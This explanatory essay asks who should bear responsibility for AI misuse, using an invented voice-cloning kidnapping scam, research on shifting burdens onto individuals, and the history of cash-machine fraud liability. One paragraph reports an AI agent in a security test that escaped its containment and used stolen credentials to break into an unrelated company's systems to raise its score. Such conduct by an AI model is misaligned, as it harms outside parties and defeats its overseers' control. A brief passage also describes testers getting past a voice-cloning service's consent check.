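# Who should bear responsibility for AI misuse: developers, deployers or users

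## Who are the parties, and what can each be held responsible for?

A person misuses AI when he causes harm by using it for a wrongful purpose, such as fraud, impersonation, harassment or planning violence. He is to blame, and victims and prosecutors can pursue him, but often they cannot find him or he has no money. The remaining question is whether anyone else should have to prevent the harm or bear the loss: the company that built the model, the business that offered it, the public that uses such tools, or the people whom offenders target. People disagree about this, partly because they mean different things by "responsible" and "user".

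### A cloned voice and a payment of $10,000

The following case is invented. A woman posts videos of herself on a social platform. An offender copies the sound from one of them and uploads it to an online voice-cloning service, which runs on a model that another company trained. He ticks a box declaring that he has the right to clone the voice, and types a few lines for it to speak. He then phones the woman's father, plays him the cloned voice sobbing, says he has kidnapped her, and demands $10,000 within the hour. The father sends it from his bank account to a payee he has never paid before. His daughter is at work the whole time. The police never identify the caller.

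*Scammers used AI to clone her daughter's voice and fake a kidnapping* (Arshad, 2026) describes a mother in Martinez, California, who took such a call in May 2026. She obeyed the caller for five hours and wired $5,400 to Mexico, which she does not expect to recover. Arshad also cites a Gallup survey, which estimated that 15 million American adults lost about $68 billion to scams in 2025. Of the scams that respondents reported, 12% involved AI or a deepfake, though the true share may be higher because victims cannot always tell.

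Seven parties besides the offender had some chance of stopping the invented fraud.

| Party | What it knew or held at the time | What it controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | That its model can imitate a stranger from a short sample; nothing about this customer | How it trained the model and whom it let use it |
| Voice service | The uploaded recording, the typed script, the customer's account details | Whether to demand proof of the speaker's consent, and whether to refuse the job |
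| Telephone company | Where the call entered its network; not what the caller said | Whether to block the call or flag it as suspicious |
| Social platform | That the videos were open to anyone | Default privacy settings, and how easily strangers can copy a video |
| Bank | The father's payment history, and that the payee was new | Whether to delay, question or stop the payment |
| Daughter | That she was safe; nothing about the call | Who could see her videos, and whether to agree a code word with her father |
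| Father | That someone with his daughter's voice was begging for help | Whether to hang up and ring her, and whether to pay |

Hardly any row shows a party with both knowledge and control. The daughter knew the one fact that would have ended the fraud but didn't know anyone needed it, while the father controlled the money but believed something false. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) find the same pattern in AI supply chains generally: developers know how their models fail but not what customers will do with them, while deployers, who adapt the models, are often smaller and less technically capable. Drawing on the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, they hold that coherent accountability requires the same actor to have knowledge and control at the same time. They argue that no single actor should carry the full burden, because none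 has the complete picture.

That may be right in general, but in this case the parties did not have equal information. The voice service had both the daughter's recording and the kidnap script on its own servers. A screenwriter could have typed the same script, but with the speaker's permission, which a service can check. Such a check is a safeguard, a measure that a developer or deployer builds in to stop misuse. Other safeguards include refusing certain requests and monitoring accounts. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* (2025), found that four of six popular services failed to take basic steps against unauthorised cloning. NBC Miami reported that those four required only a ticked box, while Resemble AI required a live recording and Descript required the customer to record a set statement of consent.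 The testers defeated Resemble AI's check by playing an existing recording from a computer. Descript's statement is hard to fake except with a clone from another service, so its check was only as strong as the weakest check among its competitors. The services may have tightened their rules since.

The daughter had little control over whether someone could clone her voice. According to Arshad, the security firm McAfee needed only a three-second clip to make a clone with an 85% match to the speaker. To keep such clips from being available, she would have had to post almost nothing with sound.

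### Developer, deployer, user and target

The developer is the organisation that trains an AI model and decides how to release it. The deployer is the organisation that uses a model in a product or service, in this case the voice service. A user is a person who gives the system instructions, and an offender is a user who intends to harm someone. The target is the person the offender intends to harm, here the father, who never used the AI system.

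One firm can be both developer and deployer. If the voice service had trained its own model, it would have made the choices in the first two rows of the table, and could not have claimed that it didn't know what the model could do. Under EU law, an operator acting in more than one role must meet the obligations of each, according to *Recital 83* as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The EU's AI Act uses these terms differently from the academic literature. Under the definitions in *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, a developer is a "provider", and so is any firm that puts an AI system on the market under its own name. A voice service that buys in its model is therefore a deployer in the sense of Reed and colleagues but a "downstream provider" under the Act. The Act defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a "personal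 non-professional activity". Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, takes authority to mean the power to decide whether, when and how to use the system, and contrasts the hospital or bank that has this power with the individual who merely interacts with the product. A deployer that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, can become its provider. It is unclear whether someone who defrauds strangers for a living is engaged in a non-professional activity.

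"User" is the most confusing of these terms because it can refer to either the caller or the father. When a company says that users are responsible for what they do with its product, it means people like the caller. An official who says that users must learn to be more careful means people like the father, who used a telephone and a bank account. Both statements sound like the same policy of individual responsibility, but the caller chose to cause the harm and the father suffered it, so a reason to punish the caller is not a reason to leave the father with the loss. Social researchers use the term "responsibilization" for shifting the job of prevention onto people like the father and blaming them if they fail.

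*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) avoids the confusion by distinguishing "AI actors", the organisations that provide or deploy a system, from "AI subjects", the people its use affects. It cites earlier research which found that the people harmed are often not the system's users. The category of subjects is usefully wider than that of targets because it includes the daughter, who lost no money but whose voice somebody took and used to terrify her father.

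### Misuse and harm that no user intended

A user becomes an offender by having a wrongful purpose, so harm without one is not misuse, however serious it is. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) recounts a cybersecurity test of an AI agent, a system that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal. The operator had disabled the agent's safety classifiers to measure its raw capability. The agent escaped its containment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of an unconnected company, trying to score higher on the test. The campaign lasted four and a half days and involved roughly 17,600 recovered actions. Nobody had asked the agent to break in, so this was not misuse, but the same actions would have been if a user had ordered them.

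Ordinary people draw a similar line. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave British and American participants a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, and asked them to rate each party's blame from 0 to 100. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user about 87 and the AI 47. When the user had only told the system to make money and it chose hacking itself, the user's rating fell to about 50 and the AI's rose to 74. Participants still blamed the user in the second case, and any rule based on purpose will be hard to apply to people who start an agent without caring how it reaches its goal.

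The EU's term "reasonably foreseeable misuse" covers any use outside the system's intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour, so it includes misuse by careless customers as well as malicious ones.

The distinction matters because the developer can blame the offender in a misuse case, whereas there was no offender in the case of the runaway agent. The offender's free and wrongful choice comes between the developer's decisions and the injury, and much of the legal argument is about how far that choice excuses the developer.

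### Blame, prevention, payment and explanation

"Responsible" can mean at least four things, and who is responsible in the kidnapping case depends on which is meant. Moral blame, the simplest, falls on the caller, though not necessarily on him alone. In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a developer that had learned from its own security tests that the system could attack banks and had released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. Participants blamed the malicious user most, at about 88 against the developer's 78, but rated the developer as the party best able to foresee the outcome. So even untrained judges distinguish between who is most at fault and who could have foreseen the outcome. Because this developer had ignored a warning, its score is weak evidence of how people would judge a careful one.

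A party can have a duty to prevent harm before it has done anything wrong. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. The researchers defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation (who should act), capability (who can) and causal influence (whose conduct contributes to the harm). The experts gave developers of general-purpose models a median of 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility on nearly all of 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also got 4 or 5 on most of the risks. People affected by AI, who may not use it themselves, mostly got 2 or 3, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable.

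This is good evidence of what experts think, but it leaves questions about responsibility open. A single score for three different things cannot show where they differ, and they differ sharply for the father, who could have stopped the payment, though it is far from obvious that he was obliged to. The panel also rated "AI users" as highly vulnerable and at most moderately responsible, which makes sense for honest customers but not for the man on the telephone. Finally, the survey asked only about actors in the "AI ecosystem", which does not obviously include the father's bank in its role as the sender of his money.

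The duty to pay determines who bears the $10,000 loss. If the law doesn't require anyone else to pay, the father bears it, because the money has already gone. To move the loss to someone else, Hilbert argues, a court has to work through attribution, causation and apportionment. For the voice service, the court would ask whether accepting a ticked box was the company's own deliberate choice, whether that choice foreseeably contributed to the fraud, and what share of the loss the company should bear. But the law can also require a party to pay without being at fault. A legislature might make the bank refund the father even if the bank did nothing wrong, on the ground that it can spread the loss over millions of customers and he cannot.

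The last duty is to explain to a victim, a court or a regulator what happened and why nothing stopped it. Reed and colleagues point out that regulation assumes the regulated firm can do this, but knowledge of risks often stays within separate companies in the chain. In the invented case, only the telephone company might be able to say where the call came from, and only the voice service might be able to say who made the clone. Companies do not volunteer much information. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 AI incidents with the involved companies' filings to the US securities regulator. Half the incidents were of a type that the company had never disclosed as a risk, and the companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of them. This is partly because the filings are meant to inform investors, so a stranger's loss belongs in them only if it threatens the company's finances.

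So a legislator could, without contradiction, blame the caller, require the voice service to verify consent, make the bank refund the money and order the telephone company to trace the call.

### The instruments

Hygiene advice tells people how to protect themselves. In a typical example, a 2023 alert about cloned voices, the FTC, the American consumer-protection agency, wrote "Don't trust the voice" and advised people to call the person back on a number they know.

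A preventive duty is a legal obligation to act before harm occurs, and a regulator enforces it whether or not anyone gets hurt. For example, the EU's AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to take measures to ensure that the systems are used according to their instructions. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes this duty as addressing misuse only indirectly.

Liability is an obligation to compensate for harm after it has occurred. It may be based on fault, as in negligence, where the defendant pays for harm caused by its failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was.

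A reimbursement rule requires a firm, such as a bank, to repay a victim's loss without the victim having to prove that the firm was at fault. The father would get his $10,000 back, and the bank would have to recover the money from someone else or absorb the loss.

Economists look for the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent a given harm most cheaply. In principle, the parties could identify the least-cost avoider themselves and assign it responsibility by contract. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, explain why this fails when the victim is a third party. The father, for example, has no contract with the voice service or the developer and could not have bargained with either before the call, so the law has to assign responsibility instead. Li and colleagues also discuss a 2019 report by an EU expert group, which wanted losses to fall on the cheapest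 cost-avoider or the cheapest insurance-taker. These may be different parties, since the voice service might be best placed to prevent the fraud and the bank to insure against it.

The least-cost avoider in the kidnapping case depends on how much a consent check, a payment delay and a family code word each cost per fraud prevented. A father and daughter can agree for free on a code word, which a marketing researcher recommends in Arshad's article. But code words prevent fraud only if families agree on them and a frightened parent remembers to ask for one while a stranger is shouting at him to hurry.

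## What does research say about making individuals responsible for their own protection?

A family that agrees on a code word takes on some of the work of preventing crime. Criminologists have studied this shift of responsibility since the early 1990s. In 1992 Pat O'Malley described a style of crime prevention that relies on prudent citizens to estimate their own risks and buy their own locks, alarms and insurance. The police still come when called, but victims who skimped on locks now look careless.

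In 1996, David Garland explained why governments found it attractive to make individuals responsible for preventing crime. Crime in Britain and the United States had stayed high for years, the police could not bring it down, and ministers could not easily admit this. So they asked shops, employers and residents to take on prevention, through publicity campaigns and schemes such as neighbourhood watch. Garland called this a responsibilization strategy. *Is the Responsibilization of the Cyber Security Risk Reasonable and Judicious?* (Renaud, Flowerday and colleagues, 2018) cites his argument, from a 2001 book, that it happened more in rhetoric than in reality. It also cites a British study in which an attempt to make a local community responsible for tackling crime mostly produced delay, because the authorities didn't treat the residents as equals.

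In 2008 Ronen Shamir connected the idea to the way market actors take on moral obligations that a law might otherwise impose, as when companies adopt codes of conduct. The authorities assume that a responsibilized person will see the duty as his own and act on it without being ordered to. This makes the arrangement hard to argue with, because there is no law to repeal. No statute obliges the father in the invented kidnapping to hang up and ring his daughter, yet he will probably feel ashamed that he didn't.

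### How the burden moves

Responsibility usually shifts to individuals in steps, none of which looks like a decision to abandon anyone. With cloned-voice scams, an official or a company first describes the scam as a danger that each family faces, rather than as a fault in voice services, telephone networks or payment systems. Advice follows, such as the FTC's warning not to trust the voice. Firms then sell products that promise to reduce the danger, such as call blockers. When somebody loses money anyway, his relatives and his bank ask whether he followed the advice, which they now treat as a standard he should have met.

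Renaud and colleagues call a risk responsibilized when people have to take precautions against it and those who become victims have to accept some or all of the blame and all of the consequences. The second condition matters more, because advice alone takes nothing away from people. A government that gave the same advice but made sure victims got their money back would not be responsibilizing them in this sense.

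An individual can get the blame before anyone knows the facts. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files and demands payment, spread around the world. Renaud and colleagues recount that some of the first news reports blamed a user who had supposedly fallen for a phishing message. When that proved wrong, journalists blamed Microsoft, then Britain's National Health Service for not installing Microsoft's patch, then the government for underfunding the health service, then the intelligence agencies, and finally North Korea.

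### Fire, smallpox and computer viruses

Renaud and colleagues ask whether it is reasonable and judicious to leave cyber security to device owners. They call it reasonable if ordinary people have the necessary skill, which the researchers doubt. For example, a sensible person might copy files to a second disk but leave it plugged in, where ransomware can encrypt both copies. They call it judicious if one person's failure doesn't hurt many others. It often does, because a criminal who takes over an email account can send malware to everyone in the address book.

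They then compare cyber attacks with risks that societies have dealt with for longer.

| Risk | Does managing it take special skill? | Who suffers if one person fails? | Who manages it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | No | That household | The householder, though the police pursue the burglar |
| Smoking | People usually need expert help | Mainly the smoker | The smoker, with official advice and some rules |
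| Household waste | No | The neighbourhood | The state collects it and residents put it out |
| Fire, infectious disease, driving | Yes | The community | The state, with rules it can enforce |
| Cyber attack | Yes | The community | The device owner, with official advice |

On this view, cyber attacks have the characteristics of fire, but governments treat them like smoking. People were at first responsible for protecting themselves from fire. Authorities later passed laws requiring precautions such as chimney cleaning, but people were too busy earning a living to comply, and the state ended up paying for specialists. Smallpox followed a similar course, with women nursing the sick at home before vaccination became compulsory. In Boston, a person who refused the vaccine faced a $5 fine or 15 days in jail.

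Three well-chosen precedents don't establish a general rule, but comparing them shows what to look for in a new risk. The comparison gives an awkward answer for AI-enabled fraud. The father needed no technical skill to hang up, and his loss did not spread to his neighbours' bank accounts, so his case sits closer to burglary than to fire on the grid above. One can reply that his $10,000 helps fund the next hundred calls, and that disbelieving your own child's voice is a kind of skill. But the argument from contagion is much stronger for malware than for scams, so a case for relieving the father of responsibility has to rest on something else.

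Renaud and colleagues criticise victim-blaming and propose giving individuals fewer duties, but they would have the state enforce those that remain. Governments would set enforceable technical standards for hardware, operating systems, email and financial transaction systems, as they do for aircraft. They would also prosecute offenders more actively and give victims practical help during and after an attack, as a health service does for patients. Individuals would get a short list of easy precautions and a help centre to explain them. The state would check that people took those precautions, with "very real consequences" for those who did not, though Renaud and colleagues do not specify the penalty.

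### What governments offer, and whether people would take more

In *Envisaging the role of Uncertainty in Acceptance of Cyber De-responsibilization*, Renaud, Flowerday and van der Schyff rely on a 2020 comparison of national cyber-security policies to assess whether governments leave people to cope by themselves. The comparison covered the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, with China as a contrast. The researchers identified the statements in each government's published strategy that gave somebody a concrete task. They found 86 tasks, or 68 after merging those that meant the same thing. They sorted the tasks by how far the government committed itself: it might do the job, monitor whether others did it, provide a service, or merely encourage people.

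The Five Eyes strategies offered individuals mostly awareness campaigns, advice, some tools and encouragement to report crimes. They offered businesses and researchers considerably more. The study's researchers pointed out that such a policy works only if people come across the advice, understand and trust it, act on it, and report attacks, and they found little support for any of these assumptions. Only the Chinese strategy provided for monitoring what citizens did online.

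A strategy document is weak evidence of what a government does, and the researchers acknowledged that individual agencies might offer more than the national strategy describes. They also chose the Five Eyes because they already regarded these countries as favoring individual responsibility, so the result is unlikely to have surprised them. I think the Chinese case is the most instructive part.

Its citizens got more supervision than people in the Five Eyes countries but about the same amount of help, so a government can intervene more without relieving individuals of responsibility for their own protection.

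Government help also works only if people accept it. Renaud, Flowerday and van der Schyff suggest that a government might endorse one antivirus package, help the victims of attacks directly, or open "smartphone clinics" where people could have their devices checked for infections. Each of these requires people to give the state access to their digital lives, and many may not trust it enough. They propose a model in which uncertainty about what the government will do makes people less willing to accept such help. They had not yet tested it, and their illustrations of public distrust include reader comments on a newspaper article and an anonymous tweet. The problem still matters for anyone who wants to replace advice with protection, because a bank or telephone company that screens people's payments and calls needs the same trust.

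### Can advice crowd out stronger measures?

Advice costs little and probably helps someone, but Chater and Loewenstein (2023) argue in *The i-frame and the s-frame* that it can do harm by weakening support for measures that would work better. They are behavioural scientists who spent much of their careers on remedies aimed at individuals, and they now think this was a mistake. They use "i-frame" for treating a social problem as a matter of individual thought and behaviour, and "s-frame" for looking at the rules, norms and institutions around the individual.

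They argue in part that individual remedies achieve little. They cite an analysis of 126 randomised trials run by two large American "nudge units", teams that work with government to change behaviour through small adjustments such as reworded letters. The trials covered 23 million people and had an average effect of 1.4%, compared with 8.7% for nudges in academic journals. Selective publication explained about 70% of the gap.

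Some experiments suggest that focusing on individual behavior can crowd out support for policies such as a carbon tax. In experiments by Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein, people who merely heard about a possible green-energy nudge became less willing to support a carbon tax, because the nudge seemed to offer a way of dealing with climate change without the cost. Support for the tax rose when the researchers told participants how little the nudge would achieve. In a field experiment in Japan, households that reported their own energy-saving actions then supported a carbon tax less than other households did. But a meta-analysis that Chater and Loewenstein cite found only a small negative effect on policy support, and another study found mixed results.

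These experiments concern energy, and it is a guess that advice on avoiding scams would have the same effect on support for regulating banks or AI companies. Chater and Loewenstein also argue that people treat causal responsibility as a fixed total, so that assigning more to one party leaves less for another. Blame does not always work this way, since Carro and Lagnado's participants heavily blamed both the malicious user and the developer that had ignored its own security tests.

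Companies may prefer the i-frame, which focuses on individual behavior, less because of psychology than because it helps them avoid regulation. Chater and Loewenstein describe how firms that opposed regulation promoted individual remedies while lobbying against systemic ones. They compare such firms to a slum landlord who blames his tenants' illnesses on poor hand-washing. The tenants should wash their hands, but they also need drains. Chater and Loewenstein accept that the two approaches can work together, as warning labels and tobacco taxes did against smoking, and that many systemic policies fail or backfire. Their findings therefore support giving people advice and telling them how limited its effect will be, more than they support giving no advice.

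### What the critics of responsibilization leave out

Individuals have to manage some risks themselves. Once the caller had the father on the line, only he could hang up. The daughter's bank could not have chosen her privacy settings, and a regulator cannot agree on a code word for a family. A theory that treats every request that people take care as an evasion by the state is not useful in these cases.

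Responsibility can also bring autonomy. Supporters see it as returning choices to people who are entitled to make them. The alternatives also have drawbacks. A bank that blocks every unusual payment will stop some frauds, but it will also stop a man from lending money to his brother. Renaud and colleagues acknowledge that responsibilization has worked for some risks, but they cite health research which found that constant responsibility can make people anxious, guilty and hyper-vigilant. Renaud, Flowerday and van der Schyff add that a citizen who has to be his own financial manager, educational adviser and security technician will probably do some of these jobs badly.

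The weakest claim in the literature is that making individuals responsible for their own protection has contributed to cyber crime. Renaud and colleagues suggest that it may be no coincidence that cyber crime grew while governments were pushing responsibility onto individuals. But people also moved their money, conversations and work online in the same years, which gave criminals more to steal. Causation may also run the other way, since governments issue more advice when there is more crime. A better test of whether the burden itself makes a difference would use cases where a rule moved losses from customers to firms, or back, while the technology stayed much the same.

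### When is the burden fair?

This work supports four conditions for making people responsible for their own protection. They must know about the danger and what to do about it, which they may not if official advice never reaches them or contradicts itself. They must be able to do it in the circumstances in which the danger arises. They must also be able to afford it. Renaud, Flowerday and van der Schyff point out that businesses that step in to help charge for it, and the people who most need help may go without. Finally, if people try to protect themselves and fail, someone must help them recover.

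Locking the front door does well on this test because everybody knows about burglars, almost anyone can turn a key, locks are cheap, and the police respond to break-ins. Householders may still bear the loss from a burglary, but they can insure against it.

The father does worse. He may never have heard of voice cloning. Hanging up and ringing his daughter is free, and easy for a calm person, but the caller has designed the call to make him panic. Afterwards, the police can't find the offender and the money is gone.

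The conditions of knowledge, ability and means help determine whether it is fair to expect a precaution, while the condition of help after failure bears on whether it is fair to leave a person with the whole loss. One can think that families should agree on code words and also that a father who forgot to ask for one should not lose $10,000. Much of the disagreement over responsibilization comes from treating these two judgements as one. The test also does not cover whether somebody else could have prevented the fraud more cheaply, so a burden that passes it may still fall on the wrong party.

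### Does the pattern hold for AI?

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, argue that making users responsible for AI harms weakens democratic accountability. They cite ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. They also cite the reminder on Character.ai, a service for chatting with invented characters, that the character is not a real person. They argue that such notices shift the work of verification onto users when the company could change the design instead. They also quote Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who told the US Senate that the company wanted to trust adults "to be responsible with the tool". Their opinion piece gives examples but does not measure how common they are. They accept that users bear some responsibility and that lawyers who cite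 invented cases deserve their penalties. Most of their examples concern honest users whom a product misleads or harms. A person defrauded by someone using AI is even further removed from these warnings, because they never saw the disclaimer.

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) analysed 962 incidents and 4,743 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports about harm involving AI. They sorted them by who built the system, who deployed it and whom it harmed. They then closely examined the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had tagged at least one report as a response. The public, meaning people going about ordinary life with no way to opt out, suffered harm in 39% of incidents, and users in 35%.

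Companies rarely explained publicly what had happened. Of 163 reports that the editors had tagged as responses, only five were official statements that a developer or deployer had volunteered, and none explained in detail what the company would do differently. Other tagged reports quoted a company's reply to a journalist or regulator, and these replies often blamed a user or a third party. When a tool for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer's spokesperson said that customers could tailor it to their own practice. The customers were hospitals, so the developer was shifting responsibility to a deployer rather than to patients.

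Responses were no more likely when it was known who was responsible. One organisation was both developer and deployer in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with tagged responses. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, but these made up 29% of those with tagged responses. Four-fifths of the incidents with no known developer or deployer involved deepfakes. In one, an anonymous caller used a synthetic version of a son's voice to ask two Canadians for legal fees.

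In 2023 pupils at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that fake nude images of female students were circulating, and there was nobody to hold to account. Parents organised meetings, the school promised to raise awareness, and the police investigated but recovered no images. A 14-year-old who said she was among the victims started a website and a charity, and went to Washington with her mother to ask for a new law. Nobody had told her that she should have protected herself, but she found that no one else was going to do this work. Richards and colleagues note that the debate over such cases focused on punishing perpetrators and largely ignored the social platforms that keep them anonymous.

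These percentages come from a collection of news stories and can't be used to estimate AI harm in general. The database depends almost entirely on English-language media and a few prolific contributors, and it would probably miss a company that quietly refunded a victim. The comparisons between groups also rest on small numbers, such as 14 of 48 incidents (29%). The study is better evidence that companies seldom explain themselves in public than that they systematically blame victims.

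Researchers seldom give individuals primary responsibility for their own protection. *Big tech, the state, or you?* (Stahl, Ali and colleagues, 2026) divides responsibility for addiction to generative AI among governments, technology companies, researchers and civil society, but not individual users. It gives the companies a key role.

The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed took a similar view. One panellist wrote that affected people lack "both the agency and systemic leverage" to reduce the risks, and that assigning them responsibility could add to the harm. This is close to the ability condition in the test above. The survey's three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

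The panel was skewed toward Europe and North America, home to nearly four-fifths of its members. Only nine members reported working for a frontier AI company, so the people who gave developers the most responsibility were mostly not developers. Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which has an interest in who pays for fraud, paid for the study and reviewed its design, although the researchers report that it did not influence the data or their interpretation. Saeri and colleagues also describe users' responsibility inconsistently, as at most moderate in their results but "moderate to high" across many risks in their discussion. They acknowledge that disagreement about responsibility is largely a disagreement about values, which more data will not settle.

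One dissenting expert, writing about discrimination by AI systems, thought users should bear more responsibility than the developers of general-purpose models. If the law blamed manufacturers for knife crime, the expert argued, they would make blunt knives, and determined attackers would switch to clubs. The comparison fits a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download, because, like a knife-maker, it has no further contact with the product. It fits the voice service in the invented kidnapping less well, because that company ran the job itself and could have refused it.

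## What happened when banks could blame customers for cash-machine fraud?

Cash machines come close to such a test. In the 1980s American and British banks used similar machines, with plastic cards and four-digit personal identification numbers (PINs), but handled disputes in opposite ways. When an American customer denied making a withdrawal, the bank had to refund her unless it could prove that she was cheating. A British bank could reply that its system was secure, so the customer must be lying or mistaken, or a friend or relative must have stolen from her.

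Anderson (1993) drew this comparison in *Why Cryptosystems Fail* and described how British customers fared. In 1985, a teenage girl pleaded guilty to stealing £40 from her father because her lawyers told her she had no defence, but the bank had made a clerical error and there had been no theft. A police sergeant in Sheffield was charged with theft and suspended for almost a year over a withdrawal on a card he had confiscated from a suspect. His colleagues cleared him by tracking down the woman who had used the machine next.

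Hundreds of customers suing British banks and building societies in the High Court had hired Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, as their expert, so he wasn't neutral. For the case, he interviewed former bank employees and criminals and studied fraud victims' statements.

### The person or the machine

Anderson traces the American rule to *Judd v. Citibank*, a 1980 case in the Civil Court of the City of New York. Judd, a customer, sued the bank for $800 withdrawn from her account, part on a February afternoon and the rest in March. She said she had never lent anyone her card or written down her code, and her employer confirmed in a letter that she was at work both times. Citibank produced computer printouts and a branch manager, who explained them and testified that not even the bank's employees could retrieve a customer's code.

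The judge observed that nobody could cross-examine the computer. The manager was not a computer expert, and he had himself described physical malfunctions in the system. If courts always accepted a printout over a credible witness, an honest customer could never win, and the judge refused to make that the law. According to Anderson, the judge accepted Judd's word.

The judge also quoted with approval a federal commission that had recommended in 1977 putting the burden of proof on banks, and he looked forward to legislation. Congress had already passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in November 1978, although Anderson describes the federal rules as following the case.

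### What an American customer can lose

Under the U.S. Code's *Consumer liability* section, the bank must prove that the customer authorised the transfer, or else that she meets the conditions for bearing part of the loss. Regulation E, which implements the Act, makes her share depend on how quickly she reports the problem. The eCFR's *Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers* gives these limits for a lost or stolen card:

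| When the customer tells the bank | The most she can lose |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning that the card is missing | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days of the bank sending a statement that shows the first theft | $500 |
| More than 60 days after that statement | Everything stolen after the 60th day and before she reports it, plus up to $500 for earlier thefts |

Beyond the first $50, the bank can charge a customer only for thefts that it proves a prompt report would have prevented. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) gives an example. A customer discovers on Monday that her card is gone but doesn't tell the bank until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, she bears $500. If he takes $600 on Tuesday and $100 on Thursday, she bears only $150, because a report on Wednesday would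 have prevented only the second theft.

A customer's carelessness doesn't increase her share of the loss, even if she wrote the PIN on the card. The 1977 commission would have made her liable for that if the bank proved it and had taken reasonable care itself. A reporting deadline is easier to apply than a test of carelessness, because a bank can record when a customer called but can't check whether her PIN was in her stolen purse.

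Under the U.S. Code, a bank that takes up to 45 days to investigate must meanwhile put the disputed sum back in the customer's account and give her full use of it. In another New York case, a customer had let a stranger use his card in the next machine. Citibank argued that this proved he had authorised the withdrawals, but the court disagreed.

Anderson cites an estimate that customers' false claims cost the average American bank about $15,000 a year, which he regards as minor. He also credits the rule with encouraging banks to adopt security technology such as video cameras, which could show who had stood at the machine.

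### What lay behind the disputed withdrawals

British newspapers and lawyers called withdrawals that customers denied making "phantom withdrawals". Anderson found that most frauds came from poor management and badly built systems, and that few needed technical brilliance.

In Hastings, a bank clerk issued himself an extra card for a customer's account and made 43 withdrawals of £200. He could hide them by printing statements at a cash machine, because the bank's software left any items already printed there off the statement posted to the customer. When she eventually complained, the bank did not believe her and harassed her. The theft came to light only because the clerk felt guilty and confessed.

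Another bank kept thefts low by making two employees share control of unissued cards and PINs. A manager abolished the procedure to save money and losses rose tenfold, but staff in the affected departments kept quiet to protect their careers. One small institution accidentally gave all its customers the same PIN. Other banks printed full account numbers on the tickets that customers dropped beside the machine. Thieves watched customers enter their PINs, picked up the tickets and copied the numbers onto blank cards. A technician in New York had done the same years earlier, but the British bank most affected stopped printing the numbers only in 1992, after Anderson had demonstrated the fraud on television.

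Anderson also listed subtler weaknesses in the banks' encryption equipment, the kind that most worried the equipment industry. Only two of these had led to losses.

Ordinary errors also caused disputes, and the official estimate of the error rate kept rising. In June 1992 the minister responsible for banks put it at no more than two in three million transactions. Under pressure from the lawsuit, the figure became 1 in 250,000, then 1 in 100,000, then 1 in 34,000. Anderson's guess was 1 in 10,000. At that rate, someone who used a machine weekly for 50 years would have about a one-in-four chance of experiencing an error.

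### Why the banks did not find the faults

Only the British bank could find out what had happened, because it ran the machines, employed the staff and kept the records. But a bank that investigated and found a fault had to pay, while one that sent the customer away left her with the loss. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, describe the result as moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else bears the cost. Bank staff knew that nobody would take complaints seriously, so they became careless.

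Dishonest employees concluded that they were unlikely to get caught. Branches turned complaints away without recording them centrally, so even a conscientious manager could not see patterns of fraud.

The banks also misread the evidence. They argued that a computer fault would scatter bad transactions across the country. Since most disputed withdrawals took place near the customer's home or work, they concluded that the customer must have been negligent. But thefts by a bank's own staff also tended to happen at machines near the victim's home, so each such theft made the banks more confident that their systems were sound.

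### Did American banks really have less fraud?

In 2006 Anderson and Moore made a stronger claim, that British banks spent more on security than American banks and still suffered more fraud. If true, putting the loss on banks would have saved even the banks money. But Anderson and Moore gave no figures and cited a single reference. Anderson's 1993 article documents British failures at length but doesn't add up either country's spending or losses. Moore later restated the claim in *How Shifting Liability Explains Rising Cybercrime Costs* as higher fraud losses per head in Britain, again without a number.

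The totals would be hard to compare anyway. A British bank that refused a refund could treat the withdrawal as genuine and might therefore leave a real theft out of its fraud figures. An American bank that paid a dishonest claimant might count a theft that never happened. Both errors would make British fraud look lower relative to American fraud than it was, so the claim could be right even if official statistics appeared to contradict it.

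The countries also differed in more than their liability rules. Visa and Mastercard had about 10,000 member banks in the United States, far more than a British customer could choose from. British courts generally make the loser of a civil case pay the winner's costs, which discourages customers from suing over small sums. Many British banks sent cards and PINs through the post, and thieves who intercepted the mail accounted for about 30% of the country's payment-card losses. Crime and technology can matter as much as the law. Italy had a worse problem with forged cards than Britain, and Anderson attributes this to fake cash machines and to real ones that could not check an account before paying out.

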